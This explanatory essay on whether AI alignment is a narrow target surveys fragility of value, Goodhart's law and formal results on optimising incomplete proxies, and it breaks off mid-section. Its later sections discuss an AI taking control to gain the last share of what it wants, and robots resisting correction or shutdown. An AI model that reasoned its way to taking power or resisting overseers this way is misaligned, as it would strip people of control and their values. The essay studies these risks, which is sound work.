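# Is AI alignment a narrow target, and would a near miss keep people alive but lose other human values?

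## What does it mean to call alignment a narrow target?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems whose goals match what people want. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea that failing at this could endanger humanity gained prominence with *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestselling book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the debate since then is about how precise alignment has to be. Some writers think the target is very small, so that an AI's goals must match human values almost exactly or the future will lose nearly everything people care about. Others think the target is larger, or that an AI aligned well enough to keep people alive would probably preserve most of what else they value. They disagree partly because people use "narrow" for several different claims.

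### What it means for an AI to have goals

An AI's goal, in the sense used here, is an outcome it keeps steering towards when circumstances change, whether or not it feels any desire. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts disaster from superintelligent AI, explain this usage in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They divide the work of any mind into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about some outcomes and not others). Their example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which finds moves that lead to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

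Some critics find this too quick. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, worries that people speculate about superintelligence without drawing on what psychologists and biologists have learned about what it means for a system to have goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* treats having goals as a matter of degree, on a continuum from simple dynamical systems through living organisms to language models, and proposes intervening on a system to test whether it really stores and stabilises a goal or only appears to. The thin sense of "goal" is enough for most of the dispute about narrow targets, because if a powerful system reliably moves the world towards some outcome, people have reason to care which outcome it is. The system's internal workings matter more for predicting whether it will keep pushing towards the same outcome in new situations.

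Skill does not fix the destination. Two excellent predictors end up with similar predictions, because the same reality corrects both, whereas two excellent generals may be fighting on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory. Roughly, it states that any agent which pursues some outcomes over others without waste behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, meaning a scale that fixes how it trades outcomes off against each other. Observation can show the beliefs to be wrong. No observation does the same for the utility function. More data and computing power may therefore repair an AI's bad predictions and leave a bad destination exactly where it was. (This is no reason to expect a bad destination in the first place. It only rules out the hope that cleverness alone will supply a good one.)

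A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Much more of the world would depend on its goals than depends on a chatbot's. If a chatbot has a slightly wrong notion of helpfulness and flatters its users, some people get poor advice, the developer retrains the model, and people, with all their other values, still run everything else. A system able to redesign industry, the landscape and perhaps human bodies would apply its slightly wrong notion to all of those, possibly with nobody left who could overrule it. It would also have far more options than it had in training, and goals that lead to the same behaviour when there are few options can lead to very different behaviour when there are many. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will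 flourish after such an AI has reshaped the world only if flourishing people are part of the outcome it most prefers among all those it can reach.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a goal or measure that stands in for what someone really wants and agrees with it in most familiar cases. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for knowledge, and a student who works a little harder for better marks usually learns more too. When a scholarship or a career depends on the marks, the student has stronger reasons to look for anything that raises them, including methods such as cheating that add nothing to knowledge. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects the outcomes that score highest on its goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what people want once they or their machines optimise it hard.

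This has happened in schools. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* notes that education authorities introduced standardised tests to monitor teaching quality, and that good test results soon became the goal.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the source of the exam example, tested how often the effect appears when a computer does the optimising. The researchers built many small artificial worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states) and drew a "true" reward for each at random. They mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, then trained agents on the proxies with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below a level it had reached at lower pressure. The paper calls the phenomenon common but not universal, which seems fair. The percentage depends on which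 toy worlds were sampled and counts every drop, however slight, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a real AI goes wrong.

One can write the same idea as an equation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses $G$ for the intended goal, $M$ for the proxy and $\xi$ for the discrepancy between them:

$$G = M + \xi$$

Optimisation then means looking only at cases where $M$ exceeds some threshold $m$, and raising $m$. In the harmless case, $G$ and $M$ remain positively correlated however high the threshold goes, and the expected value of $G$ rises to its maximum. In the bad cases, the correlation disappears or reverses. Which case holds depends on how $\xi$ behaves at the extremes, which the equation doesn't specify. So Goodhart's law describes a real danger for an AI with slightly wrong goals, but we can't infer from it how bad the result would be.

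### The target and what surrounds it

We can picture each set of goals an AI could have as a point on a map, with similar sets close together. Full alignment is at the centre. A fully aligned AI has goals that lead to a future people would judge good in nearly all respects, by their own standards, after learning more and thinking longer. An AI could qualify without being given a complete list of human values, if it cared about whatever people are trying to do and worked out the details from them.

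Near misses surround the centre of the target. They are failures in which people or human concerns still shape the outcome. Typically the AI is partially aligned, meaning its goals include some human values, or distorted versions of them, and omit or misweigh others. People survive some near misses. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, no matter how badly people come to chafe under them. Other near misses leave nobody alive. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that grants any wish any human makes, without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the destruction of humanity. This counts as a near miss because the AI did in some fashion care about people getting what they want. Both cases are illustrations, not forecasts, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs to miss the target by much more.

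Wide misses are further from the target, and in them the AI's goals have nothing to do with people. The standard example is an AI that only makes paperclips and treats everything within reach, including human bodies, as raw material. Writers usually assume that a wide miss kills everyone, but that is a separate claim, because an AI might leave people alive for reasons other than caring about them. "Survival" here means only that a human population continues to exist, even if it is a few thousand people in a well-kept enclosure.

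The map is useful, but it probably oversimplifies by placing each set of goals at a single distance from the centre. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is not a one-dimensional spectrum, and that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice. They also distinguish an AI with only some human values from one that has all of them at a very low weight. The second AI, once it had satisfied its other aims, might give people a small corner of the universe and let them live well there. An AI with nine tenths of human values and full control might fill the universe with something people would detest. It is unclear which of these AIs is closer to the target, and this is often overlooked in arguments about near misses.

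The map also doesn't show how likely people are to build each possible AI, so a region could cover almost all of it and still contain hardly any of the AIs they will build.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A target can be narrow because few possible goals qualify. *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style entry, describes human values as narrow in this sense. It claims that they have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program specifying them would be long. A random AI is therefore very unlikely to share them. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a page of reader comments on an essay by Yudkowsky, one commenter compares optimism about the future to faith in a lottery ticket picked at random: "big space, small target, poor aim". Another commenter objects that such odds have no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to enumerate the possible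 goals. This is a good objection, because there are infinitely many possible goals and different ways of counting them give different odds. Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random.

A second claim is that training seldom produces the right goals. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. This claim is about present methods, so better methods could make it false without making the set of good goals any larger.

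"Narrow" can also mean that small errors do great damage. On this view, known as the fragility of value, strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of human values leads to a future that is almost worthless by human standards. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that losing just one value could be enough. Fragility is different from complexity, though people often confuse them. An encyclopedia is complex but remains useful despite many misprints, while a four-digit code is simple but useless if one digit is wrong.

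Even if we know that a target takes up little of the space of possibilities, we know almost nothing about how often a process will hit it unless we also know how the process searches. The clearest illustration is a comparison with aircraft in Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). Very few of the ways to shape a quantity of metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are everywhere because designers aimed for flight. The same can happen without a designer. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but wings evolved more than once because natural selection favoured them. The paper is about good futures in general rather than the goals of an AI, but the same reasoning applies.

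A small target can tolerate some errors but not others. Few of the possible shapes of metal can fly, but an airliner still flies with a broken reading lamp and a dent in the galley. It does not fly with its wings fitted back to front. Human values might well be similar. A target can also be large and tolerate small errors, but still be missed repeatedly. Thousands of different bedtimes would leave a teenager properly rested, and being ten minutes out does no harm, but teenagers still miss the whole range night after night.

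This comparison may not be very reassuring about AI. Aircraft designers could crash a prototype, study the wreck and build a better one. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers will have the same opportunity, because the first AIs powerful enough to put the world past a point of no return will differ in many critical ways from the weaker ones that researchers can study safely. If they are right, AI developers can deliberately aim for a design that works, as aircraft designers did, but can't learn from failure in the same way.

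### Where the disagreement lies

One can ask how small the target is, in any of these senses, and whether it is surrounded by a region where alignment fails but people survive. If there is such a region, how large is it? And if people were still alive long after the arrival of superintelligence, would they probably also have kept their freedom, their pleasures and the rest of what they value?

Answering the first question does not answer the others. A small target might be surrounded by many survivable failures or by very few. If people survived, the probability that their world was fully aligned would depend on how likely full alignment had been compared with survivable failure. Even if full alignment were very unlikely, survivors would probably be living in a fully aligned world if survivable failures were even less likely.

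Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could in principle build an AI that cares about people in the right way, but that a rush to superintelligence will probably miss this target, and that even a near miss would probably be catastrophic. *But why would the AI kill us?* considers whether an AI might care about people just enough to leave them alone, and argues that instilling even this much care is a big alignment problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* asks whether people can get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence, and rejects the demand for an AI whose values people would be happy to see optimised arbitrarily hard. In the forum discussion *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one participant thinks that in outcomes close to the tiny target, people stay alive but lose something essential,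 while another replies that if people survive, alignment has most likely succeeded. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a different target, a mostly-great future, which has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They think humanity could survive, avoid every obvious catastrophe and still miss it.

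## Why would losing one value ruin a future that keeps the rest?

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the classic argument that an AI with nine tenths of human values would create a future far less than nine tenths as good as the best one. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Those goals must also inherit what he calls "metamorals", roughly the standards people use when they revise their moral views.

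Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like people and enjoy pleasures he can't imagine, and he thinks success would look like that. But he expects the future to be dull if it doesn't inherit human values. In his view, valuable things exist because some agent wants them and acts to bring them about, so an AI whose only goal is making paperclips would have no reason to create them.

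### Why people want so many things

Yudkowsky explained in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) how humans came to have such a variety of values. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene. An engineer designing an animal to spread its genes might give it reproduction as its only goal, plus enough intelligence to work out that eating and mating help it reproduce. It would eat because it had concluded that food was necessary, and it would see no point in sex with contraception.

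Evolution had no way to build an animal whose goal was reproduction itself. Brains that could reason about remote consequences arrived late, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Long before that, animals needed something to guide their behavior, so evolution gave them rewards for things close at hand that usually went along with reproduction, such as sweet and fatty food, sex and strong alliances. When our ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get more of these rewards, and reproduction never became the goal. Yudkowsky describes the outcome as "a thousand shards of desire".

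If he is right, human values have no shared purpose from which an AI could work out a missing value. Parents' love for their children may exist because it helped people reproduce, but parents don't love their children for the sake of reproduction. An AI that understood this explanation but didn't have that love would not acquire it through further reasoning.

An AI that cares only about happiness could eliminate freedom, even though more freedom often makes people happier. *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a website about ideas in AI alignment, gives a good argument for this. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People often suspect that some values reduce to others, for instance that freedom matters only because it makes people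 happy. If the AI can change the world only a little, it may well give people more freedom, because a little more freedom often makes them happier. A very powerful AI with the same goal can instead make a large number of brains and set each one to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Freedom seemed to be part of happiness only because nobody had this more efficient way to produce happiness.

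The Arbital entry also contrasts values with factual knowledge. A few simple principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence, can uncover a very wide range of facts, which is why brains that evolved to find fruit trees could later discover general relativity. If ethics has no comparable core, an AI that handles familiar moral problems well may fail at the next unfamiliar one. According to the entry, nobody can establish that ethics lacks such a core without first settling what makes a moral claim correct. The evolutionary account of values makes a simple core look unlikely, but one may still exist, since people do extend a few old principles, such as fairness, to cases their ancestors never met.

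### A mind without boredom

Suppose an AI has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It searches for the best possible experience and settles on one. A person would then want something different, but this AI replays the same experience forever because every other one scores lower. That experience may be as good as any that anyone has ever had, but repeating it for the billionth time seems to add little or nothing.

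One might reply that any intelligent mind would avoid getting stuck, since exploring is useful whatever one's goals are. Yudkowsky accepts that exploring is useful up to a point. He thinks most possible optimisers would explore only as long as it paid, and then spend the rest of their time on the best option they had found. Human boredom goes on demanding novelty after that point. The same dispute came up when he returned to the subject in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). One reader of the announcement insisted that efficient optimisers do show boredom, at least while they explore unfamiliar territory. Another asked whether that was like saying they experience hunger if they need to eat to live. The second reader seems to have the better of it, because a drive that exists only as a means disappears once it has stopped being useful.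 (The first reader may still be right about the timing. An AI with science to do and spacecraft to build would do varied things for a long while.)

Adding a rule against repetition would not be enough either. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but hardly anyone would want a universe full of them. The AI would need to aim for the kind of variety that people find interesting, which is much harder to specify.

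In Yudkowsky's other examples, an AI values experiences or the things they are about, but not both. One AI might care about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether the discovery or the friend is real. It could then fill the future with those feelings while nobody discovered anything or helped anyone. Another AI might care about real discoveries but not about consciousness, so it would go on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe without any witness "might as well not be".

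Some people would see value in some of these futures. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends who endorse endless repetition of the best experience, or perfect experiences without contact with reality. The future without consciousness is the most persuasive case, because it leaves no one who could benefit from whatever else the AI preserved.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one value is so important that losing it alone would ruin the future, but not that every value is. In *In Praise of Boredom* he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and says that if an alien species had independently evolved just these, people might even want to be friends with it. If strangers with so little in common with us could be good company, then most of the thousand shards are probably dispensable and the AI mainly has to get a few crucial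 things right. That is more hopeful than a picture in which the future needs human morality in all its detail. Each of those crucial things may still be intricate, though. For example, an AI that values avoiding boredom shouldn't stop people from breathing because breathing is repetitive.

Other evolved creatures raise a similar doubt. If humans died out and octopuses eventually developed a civilisation with art, music and science, many people would prefer this to an empty planet, even though the octopuses would have inherited nothing from human morals. Natural selection tends to produce animals that feel something like pleasure and pain, so the values of an evolved species are not random. AI training may or may not have a similar tendency, but contrasting human values with maximising paperclips leaves out many possible values in between.

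### Nine digits out of ten

The *complexity of value* entry on the old wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, compares human values to a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the friend they wanted. In the Arbital entry's example, 1,000 bytes of a computer file specify exactly what makes happiness worthwhile, and an AI that has 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%.

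The telephone comparison shows that being nearly right can be useless, but not that human values work this way. Telephone companies assign numbers without regard to how similar their customers are, so neighbouring numbers needn't reach similar people. But a visitor who gets a house number slightly wrong arrives next door, at a house with the same view and the same bus stop. To know which case a slightly wrong set of values resembles, we have to know how the parts of human value depend on one another.

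This also shows why complexity and fragility are separate claims. Imagine ten things that matter, and an AI that divides a fixed stock of resources among them, so that the shares $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ add up to 1. Suppose the worth of the result is a sum:

$$V_{\text{sum}} = \sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \dots + \sqrt{x_{10}}$$

The square roots mean that each further helping of the same good adds less than the one before. The best division gives a tenth to each good and yields a total of about 3.16. An AI that has never heard of the tenth good divides everything among the other nine and achieves exactly 3, or about 95% of the best result. Now suppose the goods multiply instead:

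$$V_{\text{product}} = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10})^{1/10}$$

When the goods are multiplied instead of added, the best division stays the same, but the AI that omits one good achieves nothing. Both lists of goods are equally long, so the fragility comes from the multiplication. Adding more goods to the sum would make human values more complex, but it wouldn't make the sum fragile. A taste for chocolate is plausibly one of the goods that are added, whereas consciousness looks much more like one that multiplies the rest.

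Even simple values could be fragile. A commenter on the Arbital entry imagines that people only wanted as much diamond as possible. The commenter argues that even these people would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of what they wanted. If the definition of "diamond" included some other crystal that was easier to make, they might end up with no diamond. So even if somebody found a short description of human values, its simplicity alone would not make a small error harmless.

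Some of the confusion arises because sources use "complexity of value" differently. The Arbital entry uses it for the broad conclusion that no simple goal written directly into an AI would achieve an adequate amount of value, and lists fragility among the propositions that together imply this. The LessWrong wiki treats complexity and fragility as separate theses, which is clearer.

### Grace's face

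Yudkowsky's examples all delete something completely. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, with pointing out that these are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Grace's objection begins with how the errors arise. The examples imagine an author who writes down what is good and forgets to include consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces may get every feature a little wrong, but it is unlikely to leave out the nostrils, and most of its pictures will look very much like faces. Grace expects that an AI which learned about human flourishing from many examples would similarly get much closer than an AI with a handwritten list. (She also suspects that the list could be better than the examples imply, if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.)

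Under the product formula, omitting one good reduces the total value to zero, but a small mistake about its relative importance can be nearly harmless. Suppose the AI knows about all ten goods but gives one of them half its proper weight. It then devotes about 5% of its resources to that good instead of 10%, and still achieves about 98% of the best possible value.

But an AI can also be mistaken about what one of the goods is. If it has learned to treat the feeling of friendship as friendship, it may devote a full tenth of its resources to the feeling and nothing to real friends. One factor would then be zero by human standards, even though the AI counts every good as included. A learned goal could contain errors like this even if nobody left a good out, because the feeling and the friendship nearly always went together in the examples. The Arbital entry raises much the same worry, that training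 data may not contain the cases needed to distinguish between possible values.

Another difficulty with the face comparison is that a program that draws faces normally produces typical ones. An optimiser with a learned idea of "face" would look for the highest-scoring picture of all possible pictures, which might be quite unlike the ones it had learned from. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a related point in reply to Grace: fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is, and that depends on the dynamics. To tell whether a difference between two sets of values is dangerous, we therefore also have to know what the AI does with its values, how much it controls, and what happens after its first mistakes.

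John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked under what distance metric value is supposed to be fragile. "Slightly wrong" has no definite meaning until we say how to measure the error. If we count changed characters in a computer program, a single minus sign can turn an AI that maximises human welfare into one that minimises it. Almost anything is fragile by that standard. If we count disagreements on everyday moral questions, two systems could be very close and still pursue different goals in a world new to both. If we measure the error by how much worse the future becomes, a small error can't be disastrous, by definition. The most useful measure for AI would probably be based on the mistakes that training actually makes. Grace's objection and Yudkowsky's examples are partly about different distributions of mistakes, and we can't tell from the face or the telephone number which distribution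 to expect.

### Two agents with slightly different values

The best attempt Carlsmith has seen at a general argument for fragility, rather than one that relies on a few striking examples, uses "extremal Goodhart", the form of Goodhart's law that concerns extreme cases. The true values and the slightly wrong ones mostly agree about familiar options. But a superintelligence searches a far larger range of options, where that agreement may break down completely. If it does, knowing that an outcome is the best by the wrong values gives us no information about how good it is by the true ones. We should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is not good at all.

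Carlsmith does not regard this argument as airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, which is the main gap. An AI that insists on there being happy, conscious people, but has slightly odd ideas about what makes them happy, will not choose a random arrangement of matter. Its favourite future could be worse than ours in many ways and still have a lot in common with it. Formal theorems about when optimising an incomplete goal does serious damage rely on much more specific assumptions than this argument does.

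He has since stated the claim in terms of any two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection differ slightly. Value is fragile if a future optimised very intensely for A's values is, by default, quite low in value according to B's. By this definition, fragility usually goes both ways, so an AI with slightly inhuman values might find the ideal human future as worthless as people would find the AI's.

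This is different from saying that A and B would fail to agree after reflection. Two people might begin with quite different moral opinions and converge on the same values once they had learned more and thought longer. They would then have nothing to fear from each other's ideal futures, even if the smallest remaining difference would have been disastrous. It is also possible for reflection to leave them with somewhat different values whose ideal futures are both perfectly good by either person's standards. The pessimistic conclusion about real agents needs both claims, that small initial differences survive reflection and that the surviving differences matter enormously. (The same reasoning threatens to make humans dangerous to one another, which is one reason to be suspicious of it in its most general form.)

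### How hard does the AI have to push?

An AI that pursued paperclips even half-heartedly would produce little that people value, but its goal is far from human values. A closer case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. It might behave like a properly aligned AI in nearly every situation it encountered. Its mistakes would become serious if it searched all physically possible arrangements of the world for the most "helpful" one. Carlsmith thinks slightly wrong values lead to bad outcomes only when they are pursued to some extreme, though nobody knows how extreme, or for which differences in values.

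A superintelligence might not optimise this hard, since extreme optimisation doesn't follow from intelligence alone. The paperclip example assumes an AI whose satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources, without limit, and which cares as much about the distant future as about tomorrow. A different AI might get 99% of what it wants from very few resources, and want the galaxies only for the last 1%. Some of its values might be rules about how to act rather than outcomes to maximise. On the other hand, people with superintelligent assistants might optimise very hard for their own values.

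It is surprisingly hard to say why sharing power among many AIs would make the fragility of value much less worrying, though many people feel that it would. If each AI optimises its own portion of the universe in its own way, people might get paperclips in one region and staples and thumbtacks in the others. The AIs might also bargain until they act, in effect, like one agent with merged goals. Having many AIs does make it more likely that one of them has the right values, but if values have to be exactly right, this may not improve the odds by much.

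Carlsmith considers whether competition might keep every AI below, say, 90% of what it could otherwise achieve, and so prevent the extreme optimisation that does the damage. He can't find a convincing concrete example. He also takes seriously the idea that agents who constantly have to deal with one another create something healthier than agents who optimise in isolation, but he doesn't see why the result would be better by the standards of someone without power. So a balance of power among AIs that don't care about people seems to offer little protection. It could help a great deal if people held some of the power, or if some of the AIs gave weight to what people want.

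That last possibility offers a more direct way to avoid the problem. An AI is nice, in Carlsmith's sense, if it cares to some extent about how things go by another agent's values. If it optimises hard, and one of its goals is for people to be satisfied on reflection, it will also promote their other values without having to share each one separately. The AI does have to be right about what people would endorse.

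### Before and after a takeover

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but this doesn't show that its goals will be bad. To argue that bad goals are likely, writers often rely on the fragility of value, which implies that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would be acceptable.

But fragility mainly concerns the value of what happens once an AI is in control, and contributes much less to the usual argument that an AI would take control. Suppose a superintelligence could take over easily, in many ways, without doing anything it was averse to. Even if a future run by people would give it 99% of what it wanted, it might take over to get the remaining 1%. This reasoning doesn't depend on a large conflict of values, and could even apply to a virtuous AI, unless the AI objected to taking power as such. Carlsmith observes that one possible solution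 to alignment Yudkowsky describes is an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and is therefore safe to let run the galaxies without human input to stop it. Developers who built that AI would have solved the problem of fragility, but the AI would still be in control.

If taking power is difficult, the fragility of value has more bearing on whether an AI would try. An AI that might fail has to compare the attempt with cooperating, and the value of cooperating depends on how much it likes the future that people would create. If people intend to use advanced technology to optimise the universe for human values, an AI with slightly different values may regard that future as nearly worthless, just as people may regard a future optimised for the AI's values. It would then have a strong reason to try to take over, even with poor odds. This conflict would be milder if the AI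 mostly cared about the near future, or if people made credible commitments to share power with AIs and leave them reasonably satisfied.

### What the argument needs

Losing one value would ruin a future that keeps the rest only if the rest depend on it. They plausibly depend on consciousness, but not on a taste for chocolate. The argument also assumes that errors in training would remove such a value or replace it with a counterfeit. That doesn't follow from the fact that a careless author might leave the value out. Experiments can tell us more about this assumption about training than about any other in the argument.

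The AI must then push the world far enough from familiar conditions for the error to matter, and the error must last. A machine that replays the same experience would be a nuisance if it ran for a week, but a catastrophe if it ran for a billion years and nobody could interrupt it. Grace thinks people may correct AIs faster than AIs gain influence, in which case no year's imperfect values would become final.

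The argument also requires that nothing else in the AI's goals restores the missing value. An AI with no boredom of its own, but with real concern for what people would want on reflection, would notice that they dislike repetition and give them variety. So the boredom example works only if the AI also lacks this concern, or has it in a distorted or very weak form, which means the "single blow" requires two failures. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against giving a fixed list of goods to an AI that nobody can overrule, and considerably weaker against an AI that keeps asking people what the list should contain.

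None of these conditions requires anyone to die. The LessWrong wiki illustrates the fragility of value with a badly built AI that turns people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm". If the blobs still count as people, humans have survived.

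## When does a small error in an AI's goals lose nearly everything?

Suppose an AI has 99 units of resources to divide among three things that people value: survival, freedom and novelty. An AI with the right goals gives 33 units to each. Another AI never learned to care about novelty, so it gives 49.5 units to each of the other two. Let $s$, $f$ and $n$ be the amounts, and suppose that the value of the outcome to people is the cube root of their product:

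$$V = (s \cdot f \cdot n)^{1/3}$$

The AI's error then reduces the value from 33 to 0, even though people survive and have more freedom than in the ideal outcome. If the value is instead the sum of the square roots, the error reduces it from about 17.2 to about 14.1, or 82% of the ideal.

As with the ten goods in the last section, the difference comes entirely from how people's values combine, but the list now includes survival. A few researchers have tried to work out in general when such an error is ruinous, by proving theorems about agents that optimise an imperfect goal.

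### Leaving an attribute out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes. Human utility $U$ rises with every attribute, and so does a cost function $C$. Only states with $C \le 0$ are feasible, so at some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. People can't change this world themselves, so they give a robot a proxy for $U$ that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then adjusts the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

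If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound, even if the robot doesn't dislike any of them. If some novelty were left, the robot could reduce it without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase freedom, which the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled yet.

An attribute at its lower bound is not always a disaster, as the 82% shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Their condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the set of states

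$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the following is true: for any $u$, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, utility ends at $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on which method of optimisation the robot uses.

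The condition can hold even when values add up. Let each good contribute $1 - e^{-x}$ to the total, where $x$ is the amount of it. Having none of a good contributes nothing, and even a huge amount contributes less than 1, so three goods together are never worth more than 3. But an amount of $-5$ contributes about $-147$. Negative novelty, for example, might be a tedium that people would badly want to escape. If an AI ignores this good and gains by pushing it that low, the loss is far greater than anything the other two goods could make up for. The square roots looked safe partly because they stop at zero, so we have to ask whether a neglected good can turn into a harm or only run out, as well as whether values add or multiply.

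Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimises, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, a pattern that researchers have also measured in reward models for language models. The same eventual fall happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the two neglected attributes end at zero, utility is about 14.1, so the website is worse but still has 71% of the highest possible utility.

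### Remedies in the same model

One remedy is a robot that keeps every attribute omitted from the proxy at its present level. Any improvement on the proxy is then a real improvement, as long as the proxy ranks the remaining options correctly. But the robot has to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed for it.

Another remedy is to let people intervene. At regular intervals they look at the world and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This offers no protection against the worst conceivable robot, which might destroy a great deal of novelty to gain a little freedom, so people do best to switch that robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume a more reasonable robot that never wastes resources and reduces one attribute only to increase another that its proxy includes.

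People can steer this robot by telling it to work on the most sensitive attributes, meaning those where a little more spending of resources would add the most utility. Suppose the AI in the square-root example leaves people with 49 units each of survival and freedom and 1 unit of novelty. Extra novelty is now worth about seven times as much as extra freedom, so the next proxy should include novelty. Each proxy is reliable only near the state for which people chose it, so they have to replace it before the robot moves the world too far from that state. The guarantee fails if the robot changes the world faster than people can react, or stops them from changing its goal.

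Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each step, people choose a proxy that mentions only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot keeps everything else constant. Under some further assumptions about the shape of $U$ and $C$, the world converges to the best feasible state. In this model, people can get there without stating all their values in advance, but they need a robot that accepts corrections and doesn't disturb anything it hasn't been told about, and neither property is easy to build.

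### Neth's objections

As Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the model only covers "subset proxies", which leave out some attributes altogether. A proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. People who value $\alpha x + \beta y$, but don't know the weights, might settle for $x + y$. They might also use something they don't value at all as a proxy, because it usually accompanies something they do value. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, since attributes that are hard to measure are often left out. For an AI that learns from examples instead of a list, though, wrong weights seem at least as likely as a missing attribute, which is roughly Grace's point about faces.

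Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose people value the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero, and that a state is feasible if $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that cares only about happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if people started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether the robot harms or benefits people.

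Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. The cube-root formula never falls below 0 when amounts can't be negative, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover it, even though it is a very clear case of ruin.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of some omitted attribute. It implies that an AI optimising the proxy will never reach the best outcome. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, an AI that optimises the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they started.

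With 99 units to divide, Actual Balance holds under the cube root whenever people start with at least a little of all three goods, so an AI that ignores novelty always makes things worse in the end. Under the square roots, whether it holds depends on how much people start with. If they have 25 units of each good, the total value falls from 15 to about 14.1. If they have only 20 of each, it rises from about 13.4 to 14.1, so they gain even though the AI ignores novelty.

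Neth also doubts the remedies. To find out which attributes are most sensitive, people would have to measure the ones they left out because they couldn't measure them. A more modest policy is to stop the AI when things get worse. But this requires an AI that lets people switch it off, and the damage may appear late or have some other cause. All these results concern where optimisation ends, and they don't show how soon things start to get worse.

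### An AI that passes its test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume, more generously, that researchers can guarantee before deployment that a trained AI's value function $g$ is close, in some precise sense, to the human value function $f$. They ask whether an AI could satisfy this guarantee and still be ruinous.

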